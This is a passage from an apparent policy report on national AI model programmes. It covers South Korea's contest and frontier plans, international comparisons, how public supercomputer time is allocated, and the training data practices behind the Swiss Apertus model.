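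That may be the right outcome for a programme whose purpose is shared use, since a shared model is of little value if people dislike using it. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that Motif had scored somewhat lower than the others on usability and applicability. But a company that plans to build on a base model cares more about what the model can do after fine-tuning than about the finished assistant that users judge. The ministry also praised SK Telecom for large commercial deployments and Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum, which a newcomer with few customers can't match, however good its model is.

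The ministry published these numbers in stages. On 18 August it named only the teams that advanced, and two days later it added the winner and top score in each category. It released the full table on 27 August, after Motif asked for it and the other teams agreed, so anyone can now check by how much Motif lost. The ministry says it worked out the criteria with the teams over several meetings and that none of them objected to the final version. This openness matters more because the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG AI Research before joining the government.

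Bae also criticised the process, saying in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", according to Nam. By late September the ministry was reportedly considering whether to hold the last round.

### The frontier programme

Ryu attributes the change of plan to Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026. He said government and industry both concluded that the race had entered a different phase. In early July the Korean press reported that the state would spend 5 trillion won of extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom on a home-grown model and 10,000 GPUs. The ministry replied that nothing was settled, according to 이데일리's *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요”* (2026). The draft budget two months later included very similar figures.

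The draft included 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation and 800 billion won for training data, a total of about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* that the data money should pay for around one trillion high-quality tokens, or about 0.8 won each. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the purchased text can only supplement what a developer collects from the web.

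The ministry first considered giving this work to the contest's two finalists, but then decided on an open call. Bae told parliament in October that it changed course because a frontier developer would get at least 10,000 GPUs, compared with about 1,000 for a contest team, and handing over that many without a new competition would look like favouritism. The ministry also decided to buy shares instead of making grants. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, reports both changes.

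Ryu's other reason for buying shares was that the public would share in any profits. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, adds that companies will have to match the government's investment with private money, and that the partners may set up a special company to hold the combined funds. But government ownership conflicts with the idea of a shared model, because a government that makes a grant can ask for the weights to be free, while one that owns shares loses money if they are.

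In October, Ryu said the ministry had not decided who could lead the project or whether to allow foreign investment, though the state-owned Korea Development Bank would review the finances. 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies could not yet tell how the ministry would select them or what they stood to gain.

The money was to come through a new Future Response Fund, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). The fund became the most contested item in the national budget. By the time the National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December, the parties had agreed to create the fund but cut its spending from 45.4 to 39 trillion won, according to 박 (2026) in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. Most of that cut only moved 11 projects, such as child allowances and marriage grants, to other parts of the budget. 이데일리's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원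 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026) reports that the Assembly also limited how far the government can change the fund's spending without a vote.

The frontier programme kept almost all of its funding. The ministry kept its total AI budget of 9.4 trillion won and will spend 4.6 trillion of it on chips, data and talent for a top-tier model. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry planned to open applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose where to invest around February 2027. The programme is due to start in March.

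The contest's third evaluation, also due in February, should reduce the three teams to two. The original plan gave each finalist 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027, and Ryu said it still stands. The finalists may then either join the frontier programme or adapt their models to particular industries. But Ryu also said in the same briefing that the ministry was still considering whether to support the finalists in the same way as before.

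### Whether Korea needs both

Bae wants to keep the contest because, he argues, most users do not need the most powerful model. A factory or a tax office needs one that is cheap, fast, secure and good at its particular task. Frontier models, in his view, are for other purposes, such as defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks and working on unsolved problems. He also argues that countries without one could fall much further behind. The ministry wants to keep the people and partnerships that the contest has built up over the past year, and Ryu thinks the finalists have a fair claim to the rewards they were competing for.

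There is also a technical argument for concentrating resources. Ryu says the ministry asked companies and experts whether they could catch up if it kept the contest and gave every team more GPUs, and they agreed that they could not. A single training run needs its chips in one place, so three teams with 1,000 chips each cannot do what one team could do with 3,000.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, doubts that the two programmes can stay separate, because if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and ministries will want its model and ignore the contest's. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes him wondering why the state should then continue the contest just to honour the policy. Big models do cost more to run, as Bae could answer, but private labs commonly sell small, cheap models alongside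 their largest ones, and a Korean frontier developer could do the same. Bae's case would be stronger if the contest rewarded cheap and specialised models, but benchmarks were the largest single component of the second round, and in October the ministry was still discussing the third round's criteria with the teams.

Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University argues that the government should specify what it wants and by when, because the contest was already meant to produce a frontier model when it began, and the frontier will have moved again by next year. Choi also recommends considering upgrades to the existing models and not paying for the same datasets twice. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, more bluntly criticised the ministry's explanation that the AI landscape had changed. Han wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest started, and that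 Korea lacked a strategy.

The ministry has since lowered its goal. Ryu calls it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and aims instead for a model close to the best Chinese open models. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, quotes him saying that a model at that level could solve a great many problems. The Chinese models can do so too, and anyone can download them for free. If Korea meets Ryu's target, it would therefore be spending $3.5 billion mostly for independence from foreign suppliers and for the skills it gains. Those benefits may be worth the price, but they are separate from having a better model, and the ministry has tended to present them together.

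Others object to what the spending will crowd out. 김 (2026) collected reactions to the final budget in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the state to become the first customer of Korean AI companies and to reserve some of the new GPUs for small firms and university laboratories. Kim Kee-eung of the science university KAIST fears that the effort to catch up will leave too little for fundamental research and young researchers. Park Ji-hwan, who runs a software-testing company, thinks a government in a hurry will give most of the money to large organisations. None of them opposes a national model, but a programme designed to concentrate resources will make all three problems worse.

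### How five other governments choose

**Japan** spreads its support widely. In February 2024 its economy ministry launched GENIAC, a scheme that pays for several months of computing for a group of developers and then invites new applications. The first three rounds supported 10, 20 and 24 projects, while Korea's number was shrinking. The National Institute of Informatics, a state research institute, was an early recipient and used part of the support to train a model with 172 billion weights, which it published in December 2024. The ministry later moved towards concentrating its support, as Korea has. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported that it planned to give about 1 trillion yen over five years to a new company that SoftBank, the AI developer Preferred Networks and others would set up to build a much larger model.

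**India** selects developers through a call for proposals, adds more over time, and does not eliminate any. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees. The mission chose the startup Sarvam AI first, in April 2025, then soon added three more companies, and eight further developers in September. One of those eight, a consortium of universities called BharatGen and led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, received the largest award, nearly 10 billion rupees. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights in February 2026.

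**The European Union** has mostly funded consortia. OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with €37.4 million, about €20 million of it from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. Its 20 members include universities, companies and supercomputing centres, and Charles University in Prague coordinates them. The budget is about a hundredth of what Korea plans for its frontier programme, although the consortium can also apply for time on public supercomputers. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading developers together on more powerful models. The Commission would have to choose between spreading money across member states and giving one team enough to train such a model, which it did not have to do with OpenEuroLLM.

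**The United States** chose its open-model developer through a National Science Foundation programme for mid-sized research facilities. In August 2025 the foundation awarded $75 million to the Allen Institute, a non-profit working with several universities, and Nvidia added $77 million, for a total of $152 million over five years. The far more ambitious Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, instead directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for research, including models trained on that data. The government relies on private labs for the most capable models, and in December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

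**The United Kingdom** has left much of the choice to customers. Cosine has signed up large companies for Lumen Sovereign, which the state also supports. This is a sensible way to find out whether banks and defence companies want a secure British model. It provides little evidence of demand from universities or small firms, which can't sign large contracts in advance.

### An institute, a consortium or a contest

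An institute with a standing team can start fastest. BAAI unveiled the second version of Wu Dao three months after the first, without holding a competition or negotiating roles with partners. Korea's contest also began quickly. The ministry chose its teams within two months of the launch, and they presented models to the public at the end of December 2025. But the contest has been slow to concentrate resources, because the ministry will not have its final two teams until February 2027, twenty months after it began. OpenEuroLLM planned from the start to take three years. Consortia tend to be slow because twenty institutions have to agree on the data, the languages and the design before they can start an expensive run. Agreement was easier for Apertus, which involved two universities and one computing centre.

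The contest appears to be the most wasteful method. In the first half of 2026, about a quarter of the chips went to Motif, which the ministry then dropped. In the second half, a third of the chips will have gone to whichever team loses in February. Each team also has to clean its own data and repeat experiments its rivals have already done. Some of this waste was necessary to learn how well each team would perform, since nobody could have known in 2025 that a rejected startup would get the best benchmark results of the four. A consortium avoids most of the duplication, although coordination uses some of the resources it saves.

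Choosing a single institute saves less than one might expect, because a government can't stop companies from paying for their own training runs. China's early investment in BAAI, for example, did not prevent the rush of rival models after ChatGPT.

A contest provides much more accountability than the other methods, largely because the losers have a reason to complain. After Motif's request, the ministry published a table of scores that it had not planned to release. BAAI has never had a rival in a position to make such a request, and its budget is hard to find even in the accounts of the commission that helped to launch it. A consortium usually has a public grant agreement, but when it delivers late, each of twenty members can blame the others.

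Korea's frontier programme shows that accountability can weaken quickly once a ministry stops comparing entrants. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party asked who had decided to invest 4.6 trillion won, and where. Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that he had proposed the programme himself and discussed it with the president's office and the finance authorities, but that some of the minutes had not been written up (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). At a second hearing later that month, Park said that a company with 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private money could gain a monopoly, and that the government might pressure businesses to invest. Bae said he had handed over every official record, and offered to let Park's office read the first draft of the budget but not keep a copy. The open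 call may resolve some of these concerns if the ministry publishes its scores, as it did for the contest.

What happens to the losers' work depends partly on who owns it. An eliminated Korean company keeps its staff and its model but loses the chips and some of its reputation. Motif, for example, can still sell a model that ranks higher than those of the teams that beat it. Ryu admits that the contest created a stigma for the companies it removed, and calls this an unavoidable risk of making them compete for scarce resources. The damage isn't always lasting. Kakao, a large internet company that failed to win a place as a developer in 2025, leads one of three consortia that the ministry chose in August 2026 to run a free public chatbot on Korean models.

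When a consortium drops one partner's approach, the other partners can still use that partner's work, and if the model is fully open, as Apertus is, anyone can. An institute also keeps its records, but its staff may leave, as Wu Dao's did. A government that prefers a contest could get some of the same benefit by providing chips only to teams that agree to publish their weights and training records at the end of each round. The remaining teams could then use what the eliminated team had learned. Companies would resist this because they would be giving their methods to direct competitors, and the strongest might not enter.

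A contest makes most sense when a country has several capable developers and no good way of telling which is best. Korea was in that position in 2025, while Switzerland, whose expertise was concentrated in two universities, was not. But the government learns less from each further round. In August the three remaining teams finished within 1.6 points of each other, and Ryu described the gaps in every category as very slight (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"*). If the third round is as close, small changes in the marking could decide which team the ministry drops in February, after the state has divided its chips among the teams for another half-year.

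## How public computing time is shared out

After choosing a developer, a government needs chips to train the model. South Korea plans to buy 10,000 for its frontier programme. Most countries instead start with a supercomputer that climate scientists, chemists and physicists already use, so somebody has to decide how much of its computing time to give to one AI model.

### The size of one run

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the arithmetic. Passing a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition for each weight, and working out how the weights should change takes about four more operations for each weight. In a mixture-of-experts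 model, N covers only the weights that a token passes through.

For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in this kind of work, but in a large run it spends much of its time waiting for other chips. At 35 percent use, it does about 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The run therefore needs 5 million GPU-hours, or about 50 days on 4,096 chips.

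The larger Apertus model has these dimensions, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that training it took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours. Two small corrections explain most of the gap. First, the formula ignores attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. The GPT-3 paper puts attention at less than 10 percent of the total computation in most cases, and the Apertus figure is 7 percent above the formula's. Second, each chip processed 723 tokens per second at full scale, which is about 32 percent use instead of 35. These corrections bring the estimate to 5.8 million GPU-hours.

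Even 6 million GPU-hours is too low an estimate, because it leaves out loading the weights, failures, downtime and the slow early weeks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think a team with everything already working would realistically need 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. A team that received only the amount set by the formula could therefore run out of computing time with the model little more than half trained.

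Developers also need computing time for trial runs before the main training run and for fine-tuning after it. In one kind of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and learns from how well they score. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that this takes eight to ten operations per weight per token, since the model has to write the text before learning from it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours for the next version's logged training runs, excluding fine-tuning, evaluation and trial runs, and an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours for the whole project.

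### What a large run does to its neighbours

Apertus was trained on Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. The training run used 6 million GPU-hours, about 6 percent of the 94 million the chips could supply if they ran all year. But the run lasted about three months and needed up to 4,096 chips at once, 38 percent of the machine.

Other scientists get much less computing time. An entry-level grant on Alps provides up to 8,000 node-hours over a year, according to Swissnex's *Open Call*. The relevant nodes are servers with four GPUs each, so this comes to at most 32,000 GPU-hours. The Apertus run used as much computing time as 190 grants of that size.

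GPU-hours also understate how much a training run affects other users of a shared machine. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), which gives the computing centre's account, reports that converting the text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours. But that job and the tests before it loaded shared storage so heavily that other users temporarily lost some of their access. Someone also used the centre's fast connection to check which websites had opted out of AI training. The traffic looked like an attack to internet providers, and if they had blocked the centre's addresses, every other project would have lost access to outside services too.

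The training run and other people's jobs on Alps interfered with each other, and the training slowed unpredictably until the engineers moved its data to separate, faster storage. To meet release deadlines, they also enlarged the AI group's part of the machine by reassigning nodes in software. A director who grants a run on this scale is therefore promising staff time and priority as well as chips.

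### EuroHPC's small grants

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers together with its participating states and shares out time on them. Its *AI Factories Update* (2026) reports 30,324 GPUs in operation and 145 million node-hours awarded to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 node-hours per project. Not all of this time was on four-GPU nodes, but if it had been, the average project would have received about 250,000 GPU-hours, or 4 percent of the GPU-hours used in the Apertus training run.

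Since 2025 much of the AI work has gone through "AI Factories", which are supercomputing centres that also offer advice, data and training. EuroHPC has selected 19 sites. Companies and scientists apply separately, and IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), from the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives the sizes and waiting times:

| Type of grant | Size | Decision |
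|---|---|---|
| Playground (companies new to supercomputers) | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane (experienced companies) | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days |
| Large Scale (companies) | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| AI for Science (researchers, public bodies, companies in EU projects) | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 1 month after a cut-off date |

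Small AI companies get computing time for free, and larger ones can buy it by the hour, according to LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. Grants of time to companies may take up to 30 percent of EuroHPC's share of access time. Winners of a European Innovation Council accelerator award skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue, according to ADR Association (2025).

Ordinary science proposals, such as a simulation of ocean currents, go to a committee of scientists and engineers, which ranks them on excellence. The Publications Office of the EU reports that review takes four months for some grants and six for the very largest. A start-up can get 50,000 GPU-hours within a week, while a physicist may wait half a year. The difference is partly justified, because a start-up may run out of money in six months. But the faster process also means that nobody checks closely whether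 the small grants are used well.

In return for computing time, EuroHPC requires users to acknowledge the machine in their publications, help with publicity events and submit a final report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. Individual calls can add conditions, but users have no general duty to release a model.

The ordinary grants are too small for a model like Apertus. The largest is 2.4 million GPU-hours, less than half the amount in the worked example. On modern chips, that is enough to train a model with about 34 billion weights on the same 15 trillion tokens. Several EuroHPC machines still use Nvidia's A100, which does about a third as much training per hour.

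### EuroHPC's exceptions for large models

EuroHPC has held special competitions or made individual awards for bigger models. In the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, four start-ups out of 94 applicants shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on two machines. According to LUMI, the winners were expected to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings. This is a weak requirement, since a company could meet it by publishing a paper. One winner, the Latvian firm Tilde, later released a model with more than 30 billion parameters.

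In December 2025, the OpenEuroLLM consortium received over 10 million GPU-hours (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). This is more than Apertus needed, but the hours are spread over four supercomputers in four countries, and a single training run needs all its chips in one place. The consortium planned to use the time mainly to prepare its flagship models, including by testing designs on small ones. Its website, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, now describes a model with 9 billion weights and a training run for one with 32 billion.

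The most ambitious award went to EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, in June 2026. EuroHPC and its partners had asked for an open model with more than 400 billion weights, and offered one winner up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's total computing for a year. Universities could join a team, but a private company had to lead it and show that it had already built models with over 100 billion weights, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) doesn't state how much computing EUROPA will receive.

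The prize alone can't train a dense model with 400 billion weights to the Apertus recipe. Training one on 15 trillion tokens would need 29 million GPU-hours. EuroHPC expected to add 27,104 GH200 chips to its 30,324 GPUs. If all of them ran without a break, 2.5 percent of their time over a year would be about 12.6 million GPU-hours, many of them on slower chips. Domyn's team can instead use a mixture of experts, in which each token uses perhaps a tenth of the weights. It could also train on less text or find more chips elsewhere.

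### The Swiss AI Initiative

Switzerland has set aside part of one supercomputer, Alps, for AI. The Swiss AI Initiative, run by the AI centres of ETH Zurich and EPFL, planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU-hours on Alps in 2026 (Swiss AI Initiative's *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration*). That is between a tenth and a fifth of what its GH200 chips could supply in a year.

Switzerland's programme offers two sizes of grant. Researchers can ask for up to 32,000 GPU-hours at any time, and reviewers look at these requests monthly. Projects that need more than 500,000 GPU-hours can apply in calls held twice a year. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* sets out the rules for these larger grants. A professor or senior researcher at a Swiss public institution must lead the project, though colleagues at foreign public institutions can join. External reviewers judge the science, the team, the expected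 impact and whether the work can be done in a year. Two reviewers from the supercomputing centre then check that the software is ready and runs efficiently.

That last check is sensible, because an inefficient program wastes more computing than most rejected projects would have used. The 2025 call also offered up to 2 million francs for staff and research costs, and 48 person-months of help from engineers, which EPFL spread across all the winning projects.

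The Swiss scheme offers companies much less than EuroHPC does. They may join a project as partners but may not request or use computing time. In return, the scheme is meant to give the public more of the results. Open science, including open weights and data, is one of its aims, but an application has to match only "several" of them.

The initiative granted 8.5 million GPU-hours in its third large call, according to EPFL. That would have been enough for one more training run like Apertus and little else. In a given year, a pool of this size can support either a national base model or a broad research programme, but not both unless the model's developers use fewer GPU-hours than they did for Apertus.

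### The American pool and the Indian discount

The US National AI Research Resource is mainly for academics. In January 2023 an official task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot a year later, offering time on existing federal supercomputers and cloud credits donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. By mid-2025 the pilot had supported about 400 research teams.

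Researchers and teachers at American institutions can apply for computing time, as can small firms that hold federal research grants. Reviewers read a short proposal, and successful applicants pay nothing. Allocations normally last up to a year, and most of the pilot is for open research that leads to publications. A university group can use it to test or fine-tune a model, but not to train a large one. The government funded large-scale training separately, through its grant to the Allen Institute. This keeps one big project from competing with several hundred small ones for computing time, but it means the government pays for computing twice.

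Private cloud companies own most of the chips that India's government shares out. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government invites these companies to offer GPUs at agreed prices and then pays up to 40 percent of a user's bill. Start-ups, universities, students and public bodies can all apply. By late 2025 the scheme covered about 38,000 GPUs, and users paid an average of around 65 rupees per GPU-hour, less than a dollar. At that price, the 5 million GPU-hours in the worked example would cost a developer about 325 million rupees, or less than $4 million.

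The developers India has chosen for its national models get far more computing time than ordinary users. Sarvam AI was promised 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months. If they ran throughout, that would be 18 million GPU-hours, three times what Apertus reported using and about as much as the Swiss initiative allocates in a good year. India can do this because it rents its chips and the ministry can call for another tender when a developer needs more, whereas Swiss officials have to take them from other scientists.

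Charging for computing time also discourages people from requesting hours they don't need. But universities can less easily afford the charge than start-ups with investors, and a customer who has paid most of the bill, unlike a grant-holder, will not expect to publish the results.

### Vouchers in Chinese cities

Chinese cities subsidise computing more loosely. A company rents chips from a data centre and uses a "computing voucher" to recover part of the cost from the city. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers for training models. They cover up to half of a contract, or 60 percent for a start-up, up to a limit of 10 million yuan per company. Shanghai announced a 600-million-yuan scheme in 2025. Local officials check the contract and the company's eligibility, but no scientific committee compares the projects.

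The limit keeps vouchers well below the cost of a full training run. At an assumed rental price of 15 yuan per GPU-hour, Shenzhen's maximum voucher would support a contract for about 1.3 million GPU-hours, a quarter of the number in the worked example, and the company would still pay half. Vouchers suit firms that adapt someone else's model. They also help the city's data centres find customers, which may be much of their purpose.

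Peng Cheng Laboratory's loan of chips to Baidu was even less formal, and the two released the resulting model under a joint name. A loan like this can be large, since the laboratory doesn't have to divide its machine among hundreds of applicants. But rival firms couldn't see why Baidu got the chips, and they had no published score to appeal against.

### How scarce the hours are

Only 4 percent of applicants won in Europe's Large AI Grand Challenge. In 2026, FFplus, a European programme that helps small firms use supercomputers for generative AI, opened a call that reached its limit of 250 proposals and closed in less than 24 hours. CESGA, a Spanish computing centre, called this a record. EuroHPC warns scientists that parts of its machines may be unavailable because of high demand. At one point, two supercomputers, Leonardo and MeluXina, were closed to new AI-for-science projects, according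 to a copy of EuroHPC's call on the website Granted AI.

These figures show that public computing is popular, but they are a poor measure of how much more a country needs. Applying for free computing time takes only the time to write the proposal, and a firm that would never pay for 50,000 GPU-hours may accept them as a gift. The FFplus count also stopped at 250, so nobody knows how many more would have applied. The closed machines are better evidence of need, because scientists with eligible projects could not use them at all.

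Some companies find the free hours less useful than they hoped. *The European Union’s AI Factories* (2025), a study of the first 13 sites by the European think tank Interface, concludes that the sites suit research and medium-sized models better than commercial work. Universities and research institutes dominate the partnerships behind the sites, and only three sites connect start-ups with funders. A company with a EuroHPC grant also has a fixed number of hours on one machine and must apply again for more, while a private cloud customer can pay for more chips as soon as demand for a product surges.

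### Where hours go to waste

Public computing capacity can go unused even when applicants are waiting for it. In early 2025, Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Local governments and investors had built data centres faster than demand grew, often in remote provinces or with chips that developers did not want. Vouchers make these centres cheaper to use, but they don't help firms whose software won't run there.

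Some nodes inevitably sit idle in a large run. While Apertus was training, something failed every few hours on average, and the team kept spare nodes so it could replace broken ones immediately. The program saved its progress every 250 steps, so a failure erased only the work since the last save.

New hardware wastes more computing time. A centre that buys chips from AMD, as LUMI did, or from Huawei, as Peng Cheng did, has to adapt software made for Nvidia's. The Swiss had trouble even with Nvidia's own GH200, because the operating system badly handled the way it joins processor and GPU memory. Old files filled the GPU's memory and crashed the training. Coles and colleagues traced other crashes to a Linux kernel fault that programmers had fixed in 2022 but that was still present in the newest version tested for Alps.

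Faults like these are easy to miss in small projects. If each server has a 0.5 percent chance of failing when a program starts, a job on one server will almost always start, but a job on 1,024 servers, the size of the largest Apertus runs, will start only about once in 170 attempts (0.995¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.006). Coles and colleagues saw a similar effect with a faulty Nvidia library, which made large jobs almost certain to crash at the start. The centre is now building tools that test the servers first and stop the job early if one looks suspicious.

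A country that has never attempted a large run should therefore expect to lose a good part of its first allocation of computing time to repairs. One of the Swiss repairs fixed a fault in the software that carries messages between servers, and the fix is now in the public version that other supercomputing centres use.

### One large run or many small grants

The argument for small grants is that 190 research groups will try 190 ideas, and some will work. A single large training run would use the same number of hours, and it may fail or produce a mediocre model. Small grants also train more people, and bad choices are easier to correct because the committee can choose again a few months later.

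The main argument for a large training run is that many people can use the resulting weights without using them up, whereas GPU-hours given to one project are unavailable to others. Garrido-Merchán calls a resource "subtractable" when one person's use leaves less for others, as with GPU-hours or fish in a lake.

Small projects are more useful when a good base model already exists. With a 32,000-GPU-hour grant, a group could train a model with less than half a billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, but that model would be of little use to anyone. If the group started from a finished 70-billion-weight model, the same grant would let it train on nearly 100 billion further tokens, which is a great deal of medical or legal text.

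Instead of relying on a national base model, a Swiss or Indian group can download Alibaba's or Moonshot's weights for free and use its whole grant to adapt them. A country should therefore use public hours on a large training run only if it needs something the free models lack, such as published training data, good coverage of a small language, or domestic engineers who know how to train another large model. Otherwise, it should give the hours to small projects.

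If a public computing programme needs to support very large models, it should reserve the time in advance and run a separate competition for it, as EuroHPC did for its 400-billion-weight model. A committee that ranks ordinary proposals has no good way to compare one request for 6 million hours with 190 modest ones. The winner should also have to release the model, not just publish a paper, because taking those hours from other users is justified only if others can use the result. EuroHPC has improved its terms in this respect. It let the start-ups of 2024 choose between a non-commercial release and publishing their findings, but it requires the EUROPA consortium to make its model openly available.

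The reservation need not be as large every year. Continued pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, a quarter of the figure reported for the original run. That would fit within the largest ordinary grant EuroHPC gives to companies, so a developer that starts from an existing model, its own or someone else's, may not need special treatment.

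## Training the model, from scratch or on a foreign one

Building on an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one, so a government has to consider whether its developers should start from scratch. Switzerland's developers trained their model, Apertus, from scratch. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and published enough of their records for outsiders to follow the work from raw text to finished weights. Singapore builds its public models on American and Chinese ones, while South Korea requires the teams in its contest to start from scratch.

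### The text behind Apertus

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has been copying public web pages for well over a decade. Other research groups clean these copies and publish them as datasets. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used several of these datasets for English and FineWeb-2, which covers 1,811 languages, for the others. They added program code with permissive licences, web pages about mathematics and, towards the end of training, Wikipedia and translated debates from the European Parliament. About 40 percent of the training text is in languages other than English.

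Most of the languages have very little text in FineWeb-2. Russian and Mandarin each make up about 13 percent of its documents, the 40 largest languages together make up nearly 98 percent, and some 1,770 languages share the rest. For 20 of the large languages, the team scored pages with a classifier, a small model that recognises well-structured, informative text, and kept the best third (later the best tenth). For the smaller languages, it kept a random third or tenth of the pages without filtering for quality, so that each language had the same share as on the web. This was a strange choice for a project meant to help neglected languages, because it left out most of the little text they have.

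### Opt-outs, personal data and memorised text

A website's owner can publish a file called robots.txt listing the crawlers that should not visit the site. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when crawling, so a page that Common Crawl copied in 2015 stays in the datasets even if its owner has since banned AI companies' crawlers.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied websites' crawler bans retroactively. They downloaded the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, of the million English and the million non-English websites that contribute the most text. If a site blocked all crawlers, or any of 11 AI crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot, they removed its content from every crawl since 2013. If they could not find a site's file, they kept its pages.

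Excluding websites that had opted out removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. The method filters by website, not by author, so a newspaper article pasted into a forum stays in the data unless the forum has also opted out.

The privacy filter was cruder. It replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, but did not look for names, home addresses or descriptions of people's illnesses. The team also left code and mathematics unfiltered, because ordinary numbers there often look like personal data. Separate classifiers scored pages in nine languages for abusive content, and the team dropped the worst 5 percent in each language.

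A model can also learn passages by heart and reproduce them, which creates copyright problems even if every website has agreed to crawling. To prevent this, the team used a method called the Goldfish loss. In ordinary training the model learns to predict every token. Here the training program ignores about 2 percent of them:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 if the program ignores token xᵢ and 1 if it does not, and |G| is the number of tokens it does not ignore. The program ignores about ten tokens in a 500-token passage. If the model later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess each of these tokens, and a wrong guess can lead it away from the original. The program must ignore the same tokens whenever the passage recurs, since otherwise the model could learn from one copy the tokens ignored in another. The program therefore uses the preceding 50 tokens to calculate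 whether to ignore the next one.

The team tested this by inserting passages from out-of-copyright books into the training data, some once and others up to 128 times. It then gave the finished model the beginning of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. On average, the overlap was no greater than for books the model had never seen, even after 128 repetitions.

The method failed on 22 of 10,672 test passages, which the model reproduced largely word for word. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many versions of these works with slightly different line breaks. A single extra token changes the calculation and moves the gaps, so the model can piece together the whole text from several versions. The same could happen with copyrighted text, such as a news agency's report that hundreds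 of websites have reprinted with small changes.

### What the data rules cost

Measuring how much these rules reduced Apertus's overall performance would require training it again without them. Researchers have instead tested the rules one at a time, on smaller models or in shorter runs.

The Goldfish loss does not appear to make models perform worse. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained pairs of small models with and without it, and at 8 billion weights the Goldfish version did slightly better on most tests.

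Respecting opt-outs has also done little harm to performance so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models with 1.5 billion weights trained with and without the websites that had opted out, and found almost no difference in general knowledge. But the models did worse in biomedicine when the researchers removed the major scientific publishers. The paper leaves open whether the gap grows in larger models or as more websites opt out.

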